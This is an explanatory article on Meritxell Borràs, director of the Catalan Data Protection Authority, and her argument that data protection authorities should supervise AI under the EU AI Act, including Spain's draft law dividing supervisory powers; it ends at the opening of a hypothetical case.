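# Meritxell Borràs on the role of data protection authorities in overseeing AI

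## Borràs, the Catalan authority and the two EU laws

Meritxell Borràs i Solé is the director of the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT), the independent public body that oversees how Catalonia's public sector handles personal data. She told a committee of Spain's lower house that the Catalan Parliament appointed her in February 2022 (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). APDCAT's website still pictured her under "Who we are" in September 2026 (*III Trobada de 'DPD en xarxa'*, 2026). She has a degree in pharmacy and, according to Smart City Expo's *Meritxell Borràs i Solé* (2024), a diploma in political leadership. After nine years in the pharmaceutical industry, she sat in the Catalan Parliament for most of the two decades to 2015, then joined the Catalan government as a minister. The Spanish government dismissed that government in October 2017, after the declaration of independence.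 In 2019 Spain's Supreme Court fined her for disobedience and barred her from office for 20 months.

Borràs wants data protection authorities, including her own, the Catalan authority (APDCAT), to supervise AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives APDCAT its power over personal data. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds a second layer of supervision, and EU countries have to decide which of their authorities will carry it out.

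### What APDCAT supervises

Spain has four data protection authorities. The Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) works at state level, while Catalonia, the Basque Country and Andalusia each have an authority for their own public sector. The Catalan authority (APDCAT) dates from 2002. Borràs told the committee that APDCAT and the AEPD have the same powers and duties and differ only in scope.

A 2010 Catalan law sets that scope. APDCAT can act on data processing by the Catalan government, local councils and other Catalan public institutions. Its remit also covers the public and private universities of the Catalan system, and private organisations when they provide public services or perform public functions. According to 4YFN's *Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades*, an exhibitor's entry for a start-up fair, APDCAT explains to people how to exercise their rights, advises the organisations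 on their duties and monitors whether they comply.

Most private companies fall outside APDCAT's remit. A bank or supermarket chain answers to the AEPD, even if its head office is in Barcelona, and so do the Spanish state's own bodies in Catalonia. Jurisdiction depends on the function, so a firm that runs a municipal service under contract comes under APDCAT for that service and under the AEPD for the rest of its business. For data protection, the same CV-sorting program can therefore come under APDCAT when a town council uses it and under the AEPD when a retailer does.

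The boundary is not entirely settled. Borràs was in the Congress on 26 March 2026 because of a government bill on digital services, which made the AEPD alone responsible for enforcing certain duties of online intermediaries. She objected that this would put bodies that APDCAT already oversees, such as the Catalan public broadcasting corporation, under the AEPD. She asked the deputies to add the three regional authorities to the bill.

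APDCAT is not Spain's single point of contact abroad, but Borràs said it can take part with the AEPD in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities.

### The GDPR and the AI Act

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. It governs the processing of personal data, meaning nearly anything done with information about an identifiable person, whatever the technology. It places duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and on any "processor" that handles the data on the controller's behalf. It also gives people rights against those organisations. APDCAT's website lists these rights, which include the rights to see one's data, to have errors corrected, to object, and not to be subject to automated individual decisions.

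The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, is closer to product safety law. Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión (2024) compared the two laws in *RGPD vs. RIA*, a report they wrote as law students on a placement at APDCAT, which published it without adopting its opinions. They describe the AI Act as a set of conditions for putting AI systems on the European market and say that, unlike the GDPR, it does not set out to create rights for citizens. One of the few exceptions they note is a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by certain AI-assisted decisions.

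The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and brings it to market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. A provider in a third country must comply with the Act to sell in the EU, and the GDPR also binds foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

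The GDPR covers the processing of personal data and the AI Act covers AI systems, so the same software can fall under both. Suppose a Catalan university buys an AI program to score its entrance exams. Under the AI Act, the company that developed the program is the provider and must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The university is the deployer. Once the relevant rules apply, it must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using such a system to help decide about them. The applicants' answers and marks are also personal data, which makes the university a controller under the GDPR. It needs a legal basis for using them, and it must explain what it does with them and respond when an applicant asks to see them. If the program alone decided who got in, the GDPR's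 limits on automated decisions would also apply. APDCAT already supervises the data protection side, and Borràs has taken up the question of who should supervise compliance with the AI Act.

One indication of how often the two laws overlap comes from Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión, who reviewed the AI Act's main list of high-risk uses. They counted 25 types of system and concluded that every one could process personal data, "directly or potentially". Their conclusion rests on a reading of the legal list, not a count of real systems, and the word "potentially" allows it to cover systems that may need very little information about particular people, such as software that manages road traffic. The conclusion is hard to dispute for systems that rank job applicants or assess benefit claims, because they work on information about people.

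The AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two stated exceptions. One of them allows organisations to process especially sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in AI systems, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Outside the exceptions, a system can meet every requirement of the AI Act and still break data protection law. Borràs made much the same point to the Congress when she cited recital 10 of the AI Act, a passage in its preamble, as one of many reminders in recent EU laws that the GDPR's duties and guarantees still apply.

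### Risk levels and supervisors

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, sets out four levels.

The top level now covers nine practices, which the Act bans outright as a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods or rights. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases.

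High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A system can land in this category in two ways. It may be part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery; Annex I of the Act lists the product laws concerned. Or it may serve one of the uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
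- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential services and benefits, public and private
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Much of Annex III describes things that public administrations do. That is why the category matters so much to an authority with APDCAT's remit.

Limited-risk systems are the next level down and mainly have transparency duties. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers must mark synthetic content. All other systems count as minimal or no risk, and the Act places few requirements on them.

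Two kinds of national supervisor matter for Borràs's argument. Market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act and can order corrections and impose penalties. Fundamental-rights authorities, which member states list under Article 77 of the Act, can obtain documents about high-risk systems and request tests of them, but do not enforce the Act. APDCAT has been a fundamental-rights authority since November 2024. A Spanish draft law that Borràs described to the Congress would also make it a market surveillance authority for some systems. She has also asked APDCAT's advisory council for a report on what the authority should do with its new powers, and APDCAT has published it.

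### When the high-risk rules apply

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days beforehand.

The instrument was the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The regulation is dated 8 July and was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

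The duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in the regulated products of Annex I on 2 August 2028. Some accounts of Borràs's work still give the old deadline. For example, Ara's *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights*, a newspaper article that quotes her on impact assessments, gives "next August" as the start of the obligation to assess systems.

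In the preamble to the amendments, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards and guidance were late, and member states were late in setting up their national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The second reason is closer to Borràs's concerns, because the argument over who should supervise AI in Spain was among the matters national governments still had to settle.

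Other parts of the Act are already in force. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first bans took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, followed in August 2025. Enforcement of both began on 2 August 2026, along with most of the transparency rules. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

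The postponement leaves a gap of sixteen months for the uses in Annex III. The gap may last longer for some products, because providers can generally keep selling a system that is already on the market when the rules start, without new duties, as long as its design stays the same. In the meantime, a Catalan public body that uses AI to sort applicants or allocate benefits must respect the bans and the transparency rules, but most of what could go wrong is covered by the GDPR, which APDCAT applies. Borràs stressed in 2024 that the GDPR also covers AI systems, and the delay has made that more important.

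### Her main interventions

Borràs has spoken about AI to quite different audiences. One was the technology industry, on a panel at the Mobile World Congress, the trade fair in Barcelona, which Teletimes International's *The APDCAT defends ethical and trustworthy artificial intelligence at the MWC* covered. Her other main appearances were these:

- **2024:** a day of debate on AI and data protection that APDCAT organised with the School of Public Administration of Catalonia, with academics and data protection officers among the speakers.
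- **6 November 2024:** a session on data protection in smart cities at Smart City Expo in Barcelona.
- **Late 2024:** the Catalan Parliament, where she presented APDCAT's annual report for 2023.
- **Summer 2025:** a round table at a summer course in Santander, on which APDCAT (2025) reported. She shared it with the Basque and Andalusian authorities and with the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), the state body created in 2023, and the president of the AEPD moderated.
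- **2025:** the HumanAI Forum at the TecnoCampus in Mataró, north of Barcelona, which had invited her, by APDCAT's account, as one of its experts.
- **19 February 2026:** a talk to companies that APDCAT (2026) announced for the Terrassa Chamber of Commerce.
- **26 March 2026:** the committee on economy, trade and digital transformation of the Congreso de los Diputados in Madrid.

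## Why Borràs wants data protection authorities to supervise AI

Borràs made her fullest case in Jersey in 2024, at the Global Privacy Assembly, a yearly meeting of data protection authorities from around the world. She sat on a panel about disruptive technologies with colleagues from Japan, Brazil and Kenya. APDCAT (2024) paraphrased her argument without quoting her.

Borràs argues that data protection authorities should supervise how the AI Act is applied, and that governments should give them the staff and money to do it. Most AI systems process personal data throughout their life cycle, and these authorities already analyse AI systems under the GDPR. They know about data computing, cybersecurity and assessing risks to fundamental rights, and they are independent. The Act already assigns them some high-risk systems. If they don't get this role and the resources for it, she fears AI will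 dilute people's rights, especially because she thinks the Act gives individuals no new ones.

She raised the subject again a few weeks later in the Catalan Parliament, in an appearance APDCAT announced on 5 December 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Spain*. There she added two European precedents to her argument and asked for a larger authority.

### Personal data across the life cycle

An AI system can involve personal data at several points in its life cycle, from the collection of training data to shutdown. For example, a developer may train a hiring program on old job applications. The program then reads new applications and produces scores, which are also information about people. Personal data can also leak from a trained model. *Les autoritats de protecció de dades i el Reglament d'intel·ligència artificial* (Duro Millan and Vulpe, 2025), a study that APDCAT published without adopting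 its opinions, mentions model inversion attacks, in which someone uses a trained model to reconstruct its training data.

In July 2024, the EDPB took nearly the same view in Statement 3/2024, which recommends who should enforce the AI Act. According to the news site PPC Land, the EDPB sees the processing of personal data as intrinsically linked to the life cycle of AI systems, especially high-risk ones.

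Borràs gave no figure for "most" AI systems. The claim is easy to believe for Annex III, where the two law students on placement at APDCAT found that all 25 types of system could process personal data. It is weaker for the regulated products in Annex I, since a program that monitors a lift's motor for faults, for example, may hold no information about anyone.

Even where the claim is true, it does not show that data protection authorities should also enforce the AI Act. They already supervise any model or system that processes personal data, as the EDPB stresses in a passage that Duro Millan and Vulpe cite. Banks process personal data too, but that is no reason for the AEPD to judge whether they hold enough capital.

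Borràs told the Congress in March 2026 that the new EU digital laws and the GDPR are connected by "the control of personal data", so an authority with power under the GDPR should also have power under the new laws (transcript, Congreso de los Diputados). This argument works well for a system that ranks job applicants, because an inspector would need to open the same files to check the AI Act's duty on input data and the GDPR's rules on accuracy and lawful use.

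Another practical argument supports Borràs's position, though she does not seem to have made it. The AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Duro Millan and Vulpe note that this excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The GDPR has no such limit. Someone who loses a benefit because of a computer's mistake may not know which kind of program made it, but a data protection authority can investigate both.

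### What the authorities know about AI

Her claim about experience is the easiest to check. APDCAT published a report on automated decisions in Catalonia in 2020, four years before the AI Act. In June 2024 it published a guide for developers that recommends federated learning, in which each person or organisation that holds data trains the model on their own share without handing the data to a central body.

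The AEPD has gone further and intervened in particular projects. Its *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026) reports that it warned a company in September that might introduce an AI tool for screening CVs. On 6 October the AEPD (2026) announced that it had warned two town councils about video surveillance projects with AI functions. The AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply to such uses until December 2027, but the GDPR lets an authority warn an organisation about processing it only plans to carry out. These warnings support Borràs's argument because the authority acted early and did not need the AI Act to do so.

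The skills she listed in Jersey closely follow Article 70 of the Act, which requires national authorities to have staff who understand AI technologies, data and data computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and existing standards and legal requirements. APDCAT's paraphrase of her talk covers much of that list but omits health and safety and technical standards, the subjects a data protection authority has had least reason to learn.

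### The product-safety objection

Those omissions matter because the AI Act is largely a law about products. Duro Millan and Vulpe explain that its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to make rules for the internal market. Article 16, the basis for data protection law, is secondary.

A product inspector starts with the AI system. The provider must show that the system's design, testing and documentation meet the requirements, and can then sell it to many customers. A data protection authority usually starts with a particular use, such as one university scoring one group of applicants for a stated purpose. The same program can be lawful in one organisation and unlawful in another, because the second has no legal basis for using the data or keeps them too long. An authority used to judging particular uses would have to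 learn to assess the system itself.

This is a very serious problem for Annex I products. If a surgical robot contains AI, a data protection authority can ask who sees the patient's scans, but it has no special ability to judge whether the arm will stop in time. However, the Act generally leaves such products to the authorities that already supervise them, so the remaining dispute is about Annex III. The usual danger there is a wrong or unfair decision about a person, which is much closer to what APDCAT deals with now. The fit is still imperfect, because Annex III also includes critical infrastructure, where the worry may be a failure in the water supply, and because discrimination in hiring is a matter for equality law as well as data protection.

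Borràs's claim, as APDCAT reports it, has no exceptions for cases like these. It would be stronger with some.

### Independence

The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent. Their members may neither seek nor take instructions from anyone, and a state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job.

AESIA, by contrast, is a state agency under the ministry responsible for digital transformation, which also promotes the use of AI. It manages its own affairs, but its 2023 statute makes a member of the government's team, the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, its president. The AI Act requires all national authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias, but it has no rules as detailed as the GDPR's on instructions and dismissal.

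This is probably the best part of her argument, at least where the state uses AI, as it does in much of Annex III. An agency headed by a secretary of state would have to investigate the government's own departments and perhaps penalise them. Borràs may have had this in mind when she joked to the Congress that one should not set the wolf to look after the sheep. She did not say who the wolf was, but she was talking about the authorities that will enforce the AI Act and about balancing innovation with privacy.

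A deputy from Vox, a right-wing party, said Borràs's joke about setting the wolf to guard the sheep described her own appointment. He brought up her conviction for disobedience and said she was a political activist without a technical profile. A deputy from the conservative Popular Party also raised the conviction. Borràs answered that a committee of the Catalan Parliament had found her suitable for the post. The Vox deputy replied that he did not think much of that parliament's majority either.

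Her answer addresses who had the right to choose her, but not really whether a former minister will seem impartial to people who opposed her government. That matters because a supervisor needs the trust of the people it supervises. Still, the case for data protection authorities rests on legal guarantees, which protect a director of any background from instructions. The attack on Borràs would not make AESIA more independent.

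### The powers in the Act and the two precedents

The AI Act does give data protection authorities a role, as she said in Jersey. Duro Millan and Vulpe list their tasks. The authorities receive notifications when police use real-time remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. They can see the records when police run such a search on older footage. They also take part in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision, and they can become market surveillance authorities under Article 74.

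The phrase "already gives them" overstates Article 74, which covers high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes. For these systems, a member state must choose either a data protection authority or another body that meets the independence conditions in the EU's data protection law for the police. Even so, EU lawmakers insisted on data protection standards of independence for the uses in which the state has most power over people, which supports what Borràs says about independence.

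In the Catalan Parliament she cited the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. APDCAT's summary of her speech mentions that the AI Act entrusts the monitoring of AI systems to the EDPS, but leaves out that this applies only to systems that EU institutions and agencies provide or use. The EDPS has no such role towards companies in Spain or ministries in Madrid, so her example is an analogy rather than a general rule.

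The comparison with the EDPS suits APDCAT quite well, however, because both deal mainly with public bodies that they already supervise under data protection law. EU lawmakers chose the EDPS to supervise AI in the EU's own institutions, where it was already the data protection authority. The comparison is weaker for the AEPD, which would have to supervise a national market of private providers.

Her other precedent was the EDPB's Statement 3/2024. The EDPB adopted it on 16 July 2024, two weeks before the AI Act entered into force, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities*. Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities* quotes the statement's main reason for giving these authorities a role in supervising AI, which is that they have "experience and expertise in dealing with the impact of AI on fundamental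 rights".

The EDPB said that states should designate data protection authorities for the sensitive uses in Article 74. For the other uses in Annex III, it asked states only to consider doing so, particularly where a system is likely to affect people's rights over their personal data. That is much narrower than the claim that these authorities should supervise the whole Act. The EDPB also consists of the authorities that would gain the new powers, so its support counts for less than an outside body's would.

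It returned to the question in January 2026, together with the EDPS, when the Digital Omnibus on AI was still a proposal. Pingen (2026), in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, dates their joint opinion to 20 January. They supported simpler rules as long as these did not weaken fundamental rights. Europrivacy's *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation*, which reprints their press release, gives the details that matter here:

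- Data protection authorities should help supervise the data processing in AI sandboxes.
- Market surveillance authorities could serve as the contact point when a fundamental-rights authority wants information from a company, but only to pass requests on, and without affecting the independence or powers of data protection authorities.
- The European Commission's AI Office should not overlap with the EDPS in supervising AI in EU institutions.

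The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, said data protection authorities must keep a central role in matters of personal data. The EDPB had asked governments for new powers in 2024, but in this 2026 opinion it was largely defending existing ones. It also asked the EU to keep delays to the high-risk rules as short as possible, but the EU later postponed the rules for Annex III by sixteen months.

### Staff and money

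In December 2024, Borràs told the Catalan Parliament that the country had to make a firm commitment to "resize" APDCAT. She has never suggested that the authority could take on AI with its current staff. APDCAT reported that complaints rose by 40%, claims by 22% and queries by 24% in 2023. People file complaints to allege that an organisation has broken data protection law, and claims when they have tried and failed to use a right such as access or deletion.

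Borràs presented the figures for 2024 on 26 June 2025. According to APDCAT (2025), complaints had risen by another 30% and claims by 55%. Since 2022 the two together had grown by 84.6%, while the number of staff had stayed virtually the same. The yearly increases are consistent with that total, as they compound to about 82% for complaints and 89% for claims. Borràs warned that the growth was putting a critical strain on the authority's capacity.

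In 2025 APDCAT received 232 notifications of security breaches, 27.4% more than the year before. The breaches affected at least 730,000 people.

These numbers show that the authority is busy, but not how much of its work involves AI. APDCAT's accounts of the two appearances also give no headcount or budget in euros, so it is hard to judge how much the authority would have to grow. The figures can also weaken her case, because a government might hesitate to give APDCAT more duties if it is struggling with its present ones. She would presumably answer that the money has to come with the powers, as she said in Jersey, and that any other supervisor would need new specialists too.

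The shortage goes beyond Catalonia. In January 2026 the EDPB said that it and the national authorities needed more money and staff for tasks that recent EU laws had given them, such as supervising the EU's large border and visa databases.

At the Santander summer course in July 2025, Borràs made a broader appeal. She said that AI has "endless benefits", but that for it to respect fundamental rights, citizens need to be aware of the issues, governments need to commit themselves and supervisors need the necessary tools. APDCAT (2025) does not say which tools she meant. It also mentions no disagreement over who should supervise AI between Borràs and AESIA, which was also on the panel.

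### Companies and the case for a single agency

Borràs addressed companies on 4 March 2025 at a Mobile World Congress session that APDCAT organised, according to Financial IT's *The APDCAT Participates in Mobile Congress 2025* (2025). She argued that complying with EU rules on AI and data protection is a strategic imperative, because only companies that comply will be able to compete in the European digital market. She admitted that the rules are complex, and said that regulators, public bodies and private companies would have to work closely together to give everyone legal and technical certainty (APDCAT).

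A company that wants to sell in the EU must indeed obey EU law, but this argument doesn't address how much compliance costs or whether a small firm can afford it. Borràs came closer to the problem in the Congress a year later, when a deputy asked about excessive bureaucracy. She replied that the EU should reduce the paperwork without changing the rules so far that "we lower our guard".

Neither answer explains why companies should prefer a data protection authority to a single specialised AI agency, and there is a serious case for the agency. Engineers who can test AI systems are scarce, so it makes sense to put them in one place. Providers would get one interpretation of the Act instead of several. The agency could also deal with both faulty control systems and biased hiring programs, whether or not they used personal data. Under Borràs's approach, four data protection authorities would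 apply the Act in Spain, each in its own area. Borràs herself has told the Congress that the draft Spanish AI law does too little to organise cooperation between all the authorities involved.

But even if a single agency supervised AI, a company whose AI uses personal data would still answer to the AEPD or APDCAT under the GDPR, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee compliance with data protection rules. Borràs's plan could therefore leave that company with one supervisor fewer. The maker of the lift software would gain nothing from the plan and would have to explain how its motors work to privacy specialists.

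## Who supervises AI in Spain, and what is left to Catalonia

The Spanish government's bill to apply the AI Act, the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), divides supervision among AESIA, the data protection authorities, the judiciary's governing council and several financial and product regulators. APDCAT would enforce the Act for a few uses of AI, mainly in biometrics and migration. AESIA would supervise AI in education, employment and public benefits, where Catalan public bodies have the most reason to use it.

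APDCAT also has powers under the Act that do not depend on the bill. Some belong to every data protection authority, and others come from Spain's decision to list APDCAT as a fundamental-rights authority. None of them lets APDCAT order anyone to change an AI system or switch it off.

### What every data protection authority gets

Most of these powers concern remote biometric identification by the police. The AI Act bans the police from using it in real time in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Under Article 5(4), a police force that relies on an exception must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use, leaving out sensitive operational details. Both authorities report to the European Commission once a year. A judge or an independent administrative body authorises each use,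 so APDCAT would learn of it but have no say in whether it went ahead.

These notices are unlikely to arrive for now, because the police can use the exceptions only if national law provides for them. In a legal report on an earlier draft of the Spanish bill, the AEPD (2026) pointed out that the draft punished unauthorised real-time identification but had no rules on how to get authorisation. Article 1 of the June bill, which lists what the bill regulates, does not mention such rules either.

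Searches of recorded footage are more likely to concern APDCAT. Suppose the Mossos d'Esquadra, the Catalan police, compare a suspect's photograph with recordings from a railway station. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26(10) will require them to document the search in the police file, and APDCAT will be able to ask for that record. The Mossos will also have to send APDCAT a yearly report on their use of such systems. If APDCAT finds a problem, it has to act under data protection law, because Article 26 only entitles it to information.

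The remaining power concerns regulatory sandboxes. Each member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027. Under Article 57(10), as amended in July 2026, the authority in charge must involve the competent data protection authority whenever a system on trial processes personal data. The data protection authority supervises only that aspect. Under Article 57(12), an authority that has helped to supervise a trial and given guidance cannot fine a company that followed the guidance in good faith.

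### What Spain's list adds

Spain's list of fundamental-rights authorities included the AEPD, APDCAT and the Andalusian authority, but initially omitted the Basque one. A data protection authority therefore gets the Article 77 powers only if the state puts it on the list.

In a report that Borràs had requested, APDCAT's Data Protection Advisory Council counted five powers that come with the listing, including access to documents, requests for tests, and notice of serious incidents and risks. APDCAT's summary of the report describes access to documents as it stood before July 2026. Before then, a listed authority could request documents about the high-risk systems in Annex III and only had to inform the market surveillance authority of the request.

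A listed authority must now ask the market surveillance authority for the documents. The market surveillance authority has to hand them over without undue delay, after obtaining them from the provider or deployer if necessary. The European Union also widened the power, since the new wording covers information as well as documents and no longer mentions Annex III. As before, the listed authority must need the material for its own work.

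The change makes the Article 77 route slower, but the new article leaves APDCAT's existing powers intact. Under the GDPR, APDCAT can order a public body to hand over whatever it needs to investigate the use of personal data. Duro Millan and Vulpe conclude from recital 157 of the AI Act that operators must also give data protection authorities the documentation produced under the Act when those authorities are working on a GDPR case. If that reading is right, the slower route matters much less to APDCAT than to an equality body, which has no GDPR powers.

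If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken the law on fundamental rights, APDCAT can send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request to test the system. That authority organises the test and must involve APDCAT closely.

APDCAT relies on the market surveillance authority to tell it about serious incidents. Providers report these incidents to the authority, which under Article 73(7) must inform the listed bodies if an incident breached EU law protecting fundamental rights. The authority has no such duty when an incident only damages someone's health, critical infrastructure, property or the environment. Under Article 79, the authority must also inform and cooperate with the listed bodies when it finds that a system puts fundamental rights at risk.

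The Spanish bill adds deadlines for cases where a high-risk system complies with the AI Act but still threatens fundamental rights. The market surveillance authority has ten working days to notify the listed bodies and ask for their opinion, and they have another ten to give it. APDCAT would have to pass on any evidence it found of an offence under the Act.

### What only a market surveillance authority can do

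A market surveillance authority can open an investigation with or without a complaint. It can demand a provider's technical documentation, the data used to train and test the system and, in some cases, the source code. Under the Spanish bill it could also order laboratory tests, and the provider would pay for them if they revealed a breach. In an emergency it could have a system disabled for up to three months before opening formal proceedings.

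Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For serious offences, which include most breaches of the high-risk rules, the limit is €7.5 million or 1%.

The AI Act lets member states decide whether to fine public bodies. Article 39 of the bill replaces fines with a declaration that the body broke the law, a formal warning and, where necessary, an order to put things right. Some police conduct would therefore carry a very light penalty. A force that searched recorded footage for a suspect without requesting the required authorisation would commit only a "minor" offence and receive a warning.

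APDCAT's own advisory council saw no legal obstacle to APDCAT becoming a market surveillance authority. According to APDCAT, the council noted that the European Parliament had wanted the Act to create dedicated supervisory authorities, but that the final text lets each state decide and allows several authorities to coexist, so the existence of AESIA does not rule out others. The council is right about the law, and the government's bill relies on the same freedom, but this shows only that Spain may choose APDCAT. The council also said that APDCAT would need a larger budget, new kinds of specialist and changes to its organisation.

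### The government's bill

The cabinet approved the bill on 26 May 2026, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026), and the Congress published it on 12 June. Its explanatory memorandum outlines who would supervise AI in each field. The AEPD would cover border management and biometrics, the General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) justice, the sectoral regulators their own fields, and AESIA the rest. The memorandum does not name the regional data protection authorities.

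Article 5, which would be binding, does name them. It designates the AEPD and the regional authorities together, each within its own area of competence. For the uses in Annex III, the division looks like this:

| Use of AI | Market surveillance authority under the bill |
|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification and biometric categorisation | AEPD and regional authorities; CGPJ for policing and courts; AESIA for elections |
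| Emotion recognition | AESIA; AEPD and regional authorities for migration and borders; CGPJ for policing and courts |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment | AESIA |
| Public benefits and essential services | AESIA |
| Credit scoring | Bank of Spain or the securities regulator (CNMV), for the firms they supervise |
| Life and health insurance | Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds |
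| Policing and courts | CGPJ |
| Migration, asylum and borders | AEPD and regional authorities |
| Influencing elections | AESIA |

The data protection authorities would also enforce two of the Act's bans. One prohibits building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately. The other covers systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as a person's religion or political opinions.

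This is more than the memorandum suggests, but it would not give APDCAT much to do. Border control is the Spanish state's responsibility, so few Catalan bodies will use AI for it. Biometrics is more likely to give APDCAT work. For example, it might have to supervise a municipal sports centre that used facial recognition to identify banned visitors. It would not have to supervise a gate that only verified members' identities, because the Act does not treat that as high-risk. A university that used AI to score entrance exams would answer to AESIA under the AI Act and to APDCAT under the GDPR. The bill thus separates the two kinds of supervision in the cases where Borràs has the best argument for combining them.

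It is also unclear how far APDCAT could go in its own field. Many of the AI Act's duties fall on providers, which are usually private companies outside APDCAT's remit. If the sports centre's cameras were badly designed, APDCAT could presumably act against the sports centre, but action against the manufacturer might fall to the AEPD. Article 5 does not define the boundary between the two authorities' competences.

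The earlier draft would also have had the data protection authorities supervise AI used in policing. The AEPD asked the government to reconsider. It argued that the CGPJ and the public prosecutor's office already supervise the use of personal data for judicial purposes, and would be better placed to supervise AI that helps to prevent, detect or prosecute crime. The June bill makes the CGPJ the supervisor of these systems. This is awkward for Borràs, because Spain's largest data protection authority turned down one of the fields for which Article 74(8) specifically mentions such authorities. The AEPD's reason is not entirely convincing, since the police analyse a lot of data before a case reaches a court. APDCAT would still supervise how the Mossos handle personal data, so the force would have different supervisors for its data and its AI.

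The AEPD's other objections were about its independence from AESIA, and the government met several of them. The earlier draft let AESIA adopt measures itself after a serious incident, but the June bill lets it only propose, promote or coordinate them. AESIA may help another authority exercise its powers only if this does not affect that authority's independence.

The bill would also require the government, within six months of the law taking effect, to start the process of giving AESIA full independence, including freedom from instructions and a fixed list of grounds for dismissing its directors. AESIA would not become responsible for AI in elections until that reform took effect, so the government seems to accept that the agency is not yet independent enough for such a sensitive task. The reform would remove much of Borràs's objection to AESIA, but the bill would let the agency supervise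 AI in public benefits and schools before the reform was complete.

The June text provides some of the cooperation that Borràs had found lacking in the draft. It would set up a joint commission of market surveillance authorities, chaired by AESIA and including the regional authorities. An authority would have to ask for another's opinion before making a decision that might affect the other's interests or powers. The commission's decisions would not bind the CGPJ or any "independent administrative authority". That description fits the AEPD and presumably APDCAT too, though the bill does not say so explicitly.

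Funding remains a problem. The government's impact assessment for the earlier draft put the cost to the public budget at zero, on the grounds that AESIA already had staff who could help the other authorities. The AEPD replied that this broke the AI Act's requirement to give authorities adequate resources. It estimated that it needed €3 million for a new AI department with 31 posts and seven support posts, and later added €450,000 for further tasks. Those figures include policing work the AEPD no longer has to do, but they give some idea of what even a partial role costs.

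The bill would require Spanish state bodies to contribute to an inventory of the AI systems they use in administrative procedures, and each to appoint an AI delegate. The Spanish government exempted regional and local bodies, including Catalonia's, because they have the right to organise themselves. The Catalan government could adopt similar rules for its own departments. It has less freedom over supervision, because the bill rests mainly on the state's exclusive power to guarantee equal basic conditions for all Spaniards. APDCAT's part in enforcing the AI Act would therefore depend on a Spanish law, whereas its data protection role has a basis in Catalonia's Statute of Autonomy.

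The bill went to the same committee that had heard Borràs in March, and amendments were due by 30 June. It was still there in August, according to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), a background dossier with the same title as the bill. Germany had passed its own law on 28 July, while France and Ireland were still working on theirs. As the bill's memorandum explains, only a law can define offences and give authorities the power to punish them. By that reasoning, no Spanish authority can fine anyone under the AI Act until the bill passes, even for breaking the bans already in force.

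### When a benefits system goes wrong

Suppose the bill has become law unchanged and the high-risk rules apply. A Catalan government department buys an AI system to help decide who gets a housing benefit. Staff later discover that the system has scored applicants of one ethnic origin lower than others with the same income and needs, and that the department has turned some of them away as a result. EU law forbids this kind of discrimination, so it counts as a serious incident.

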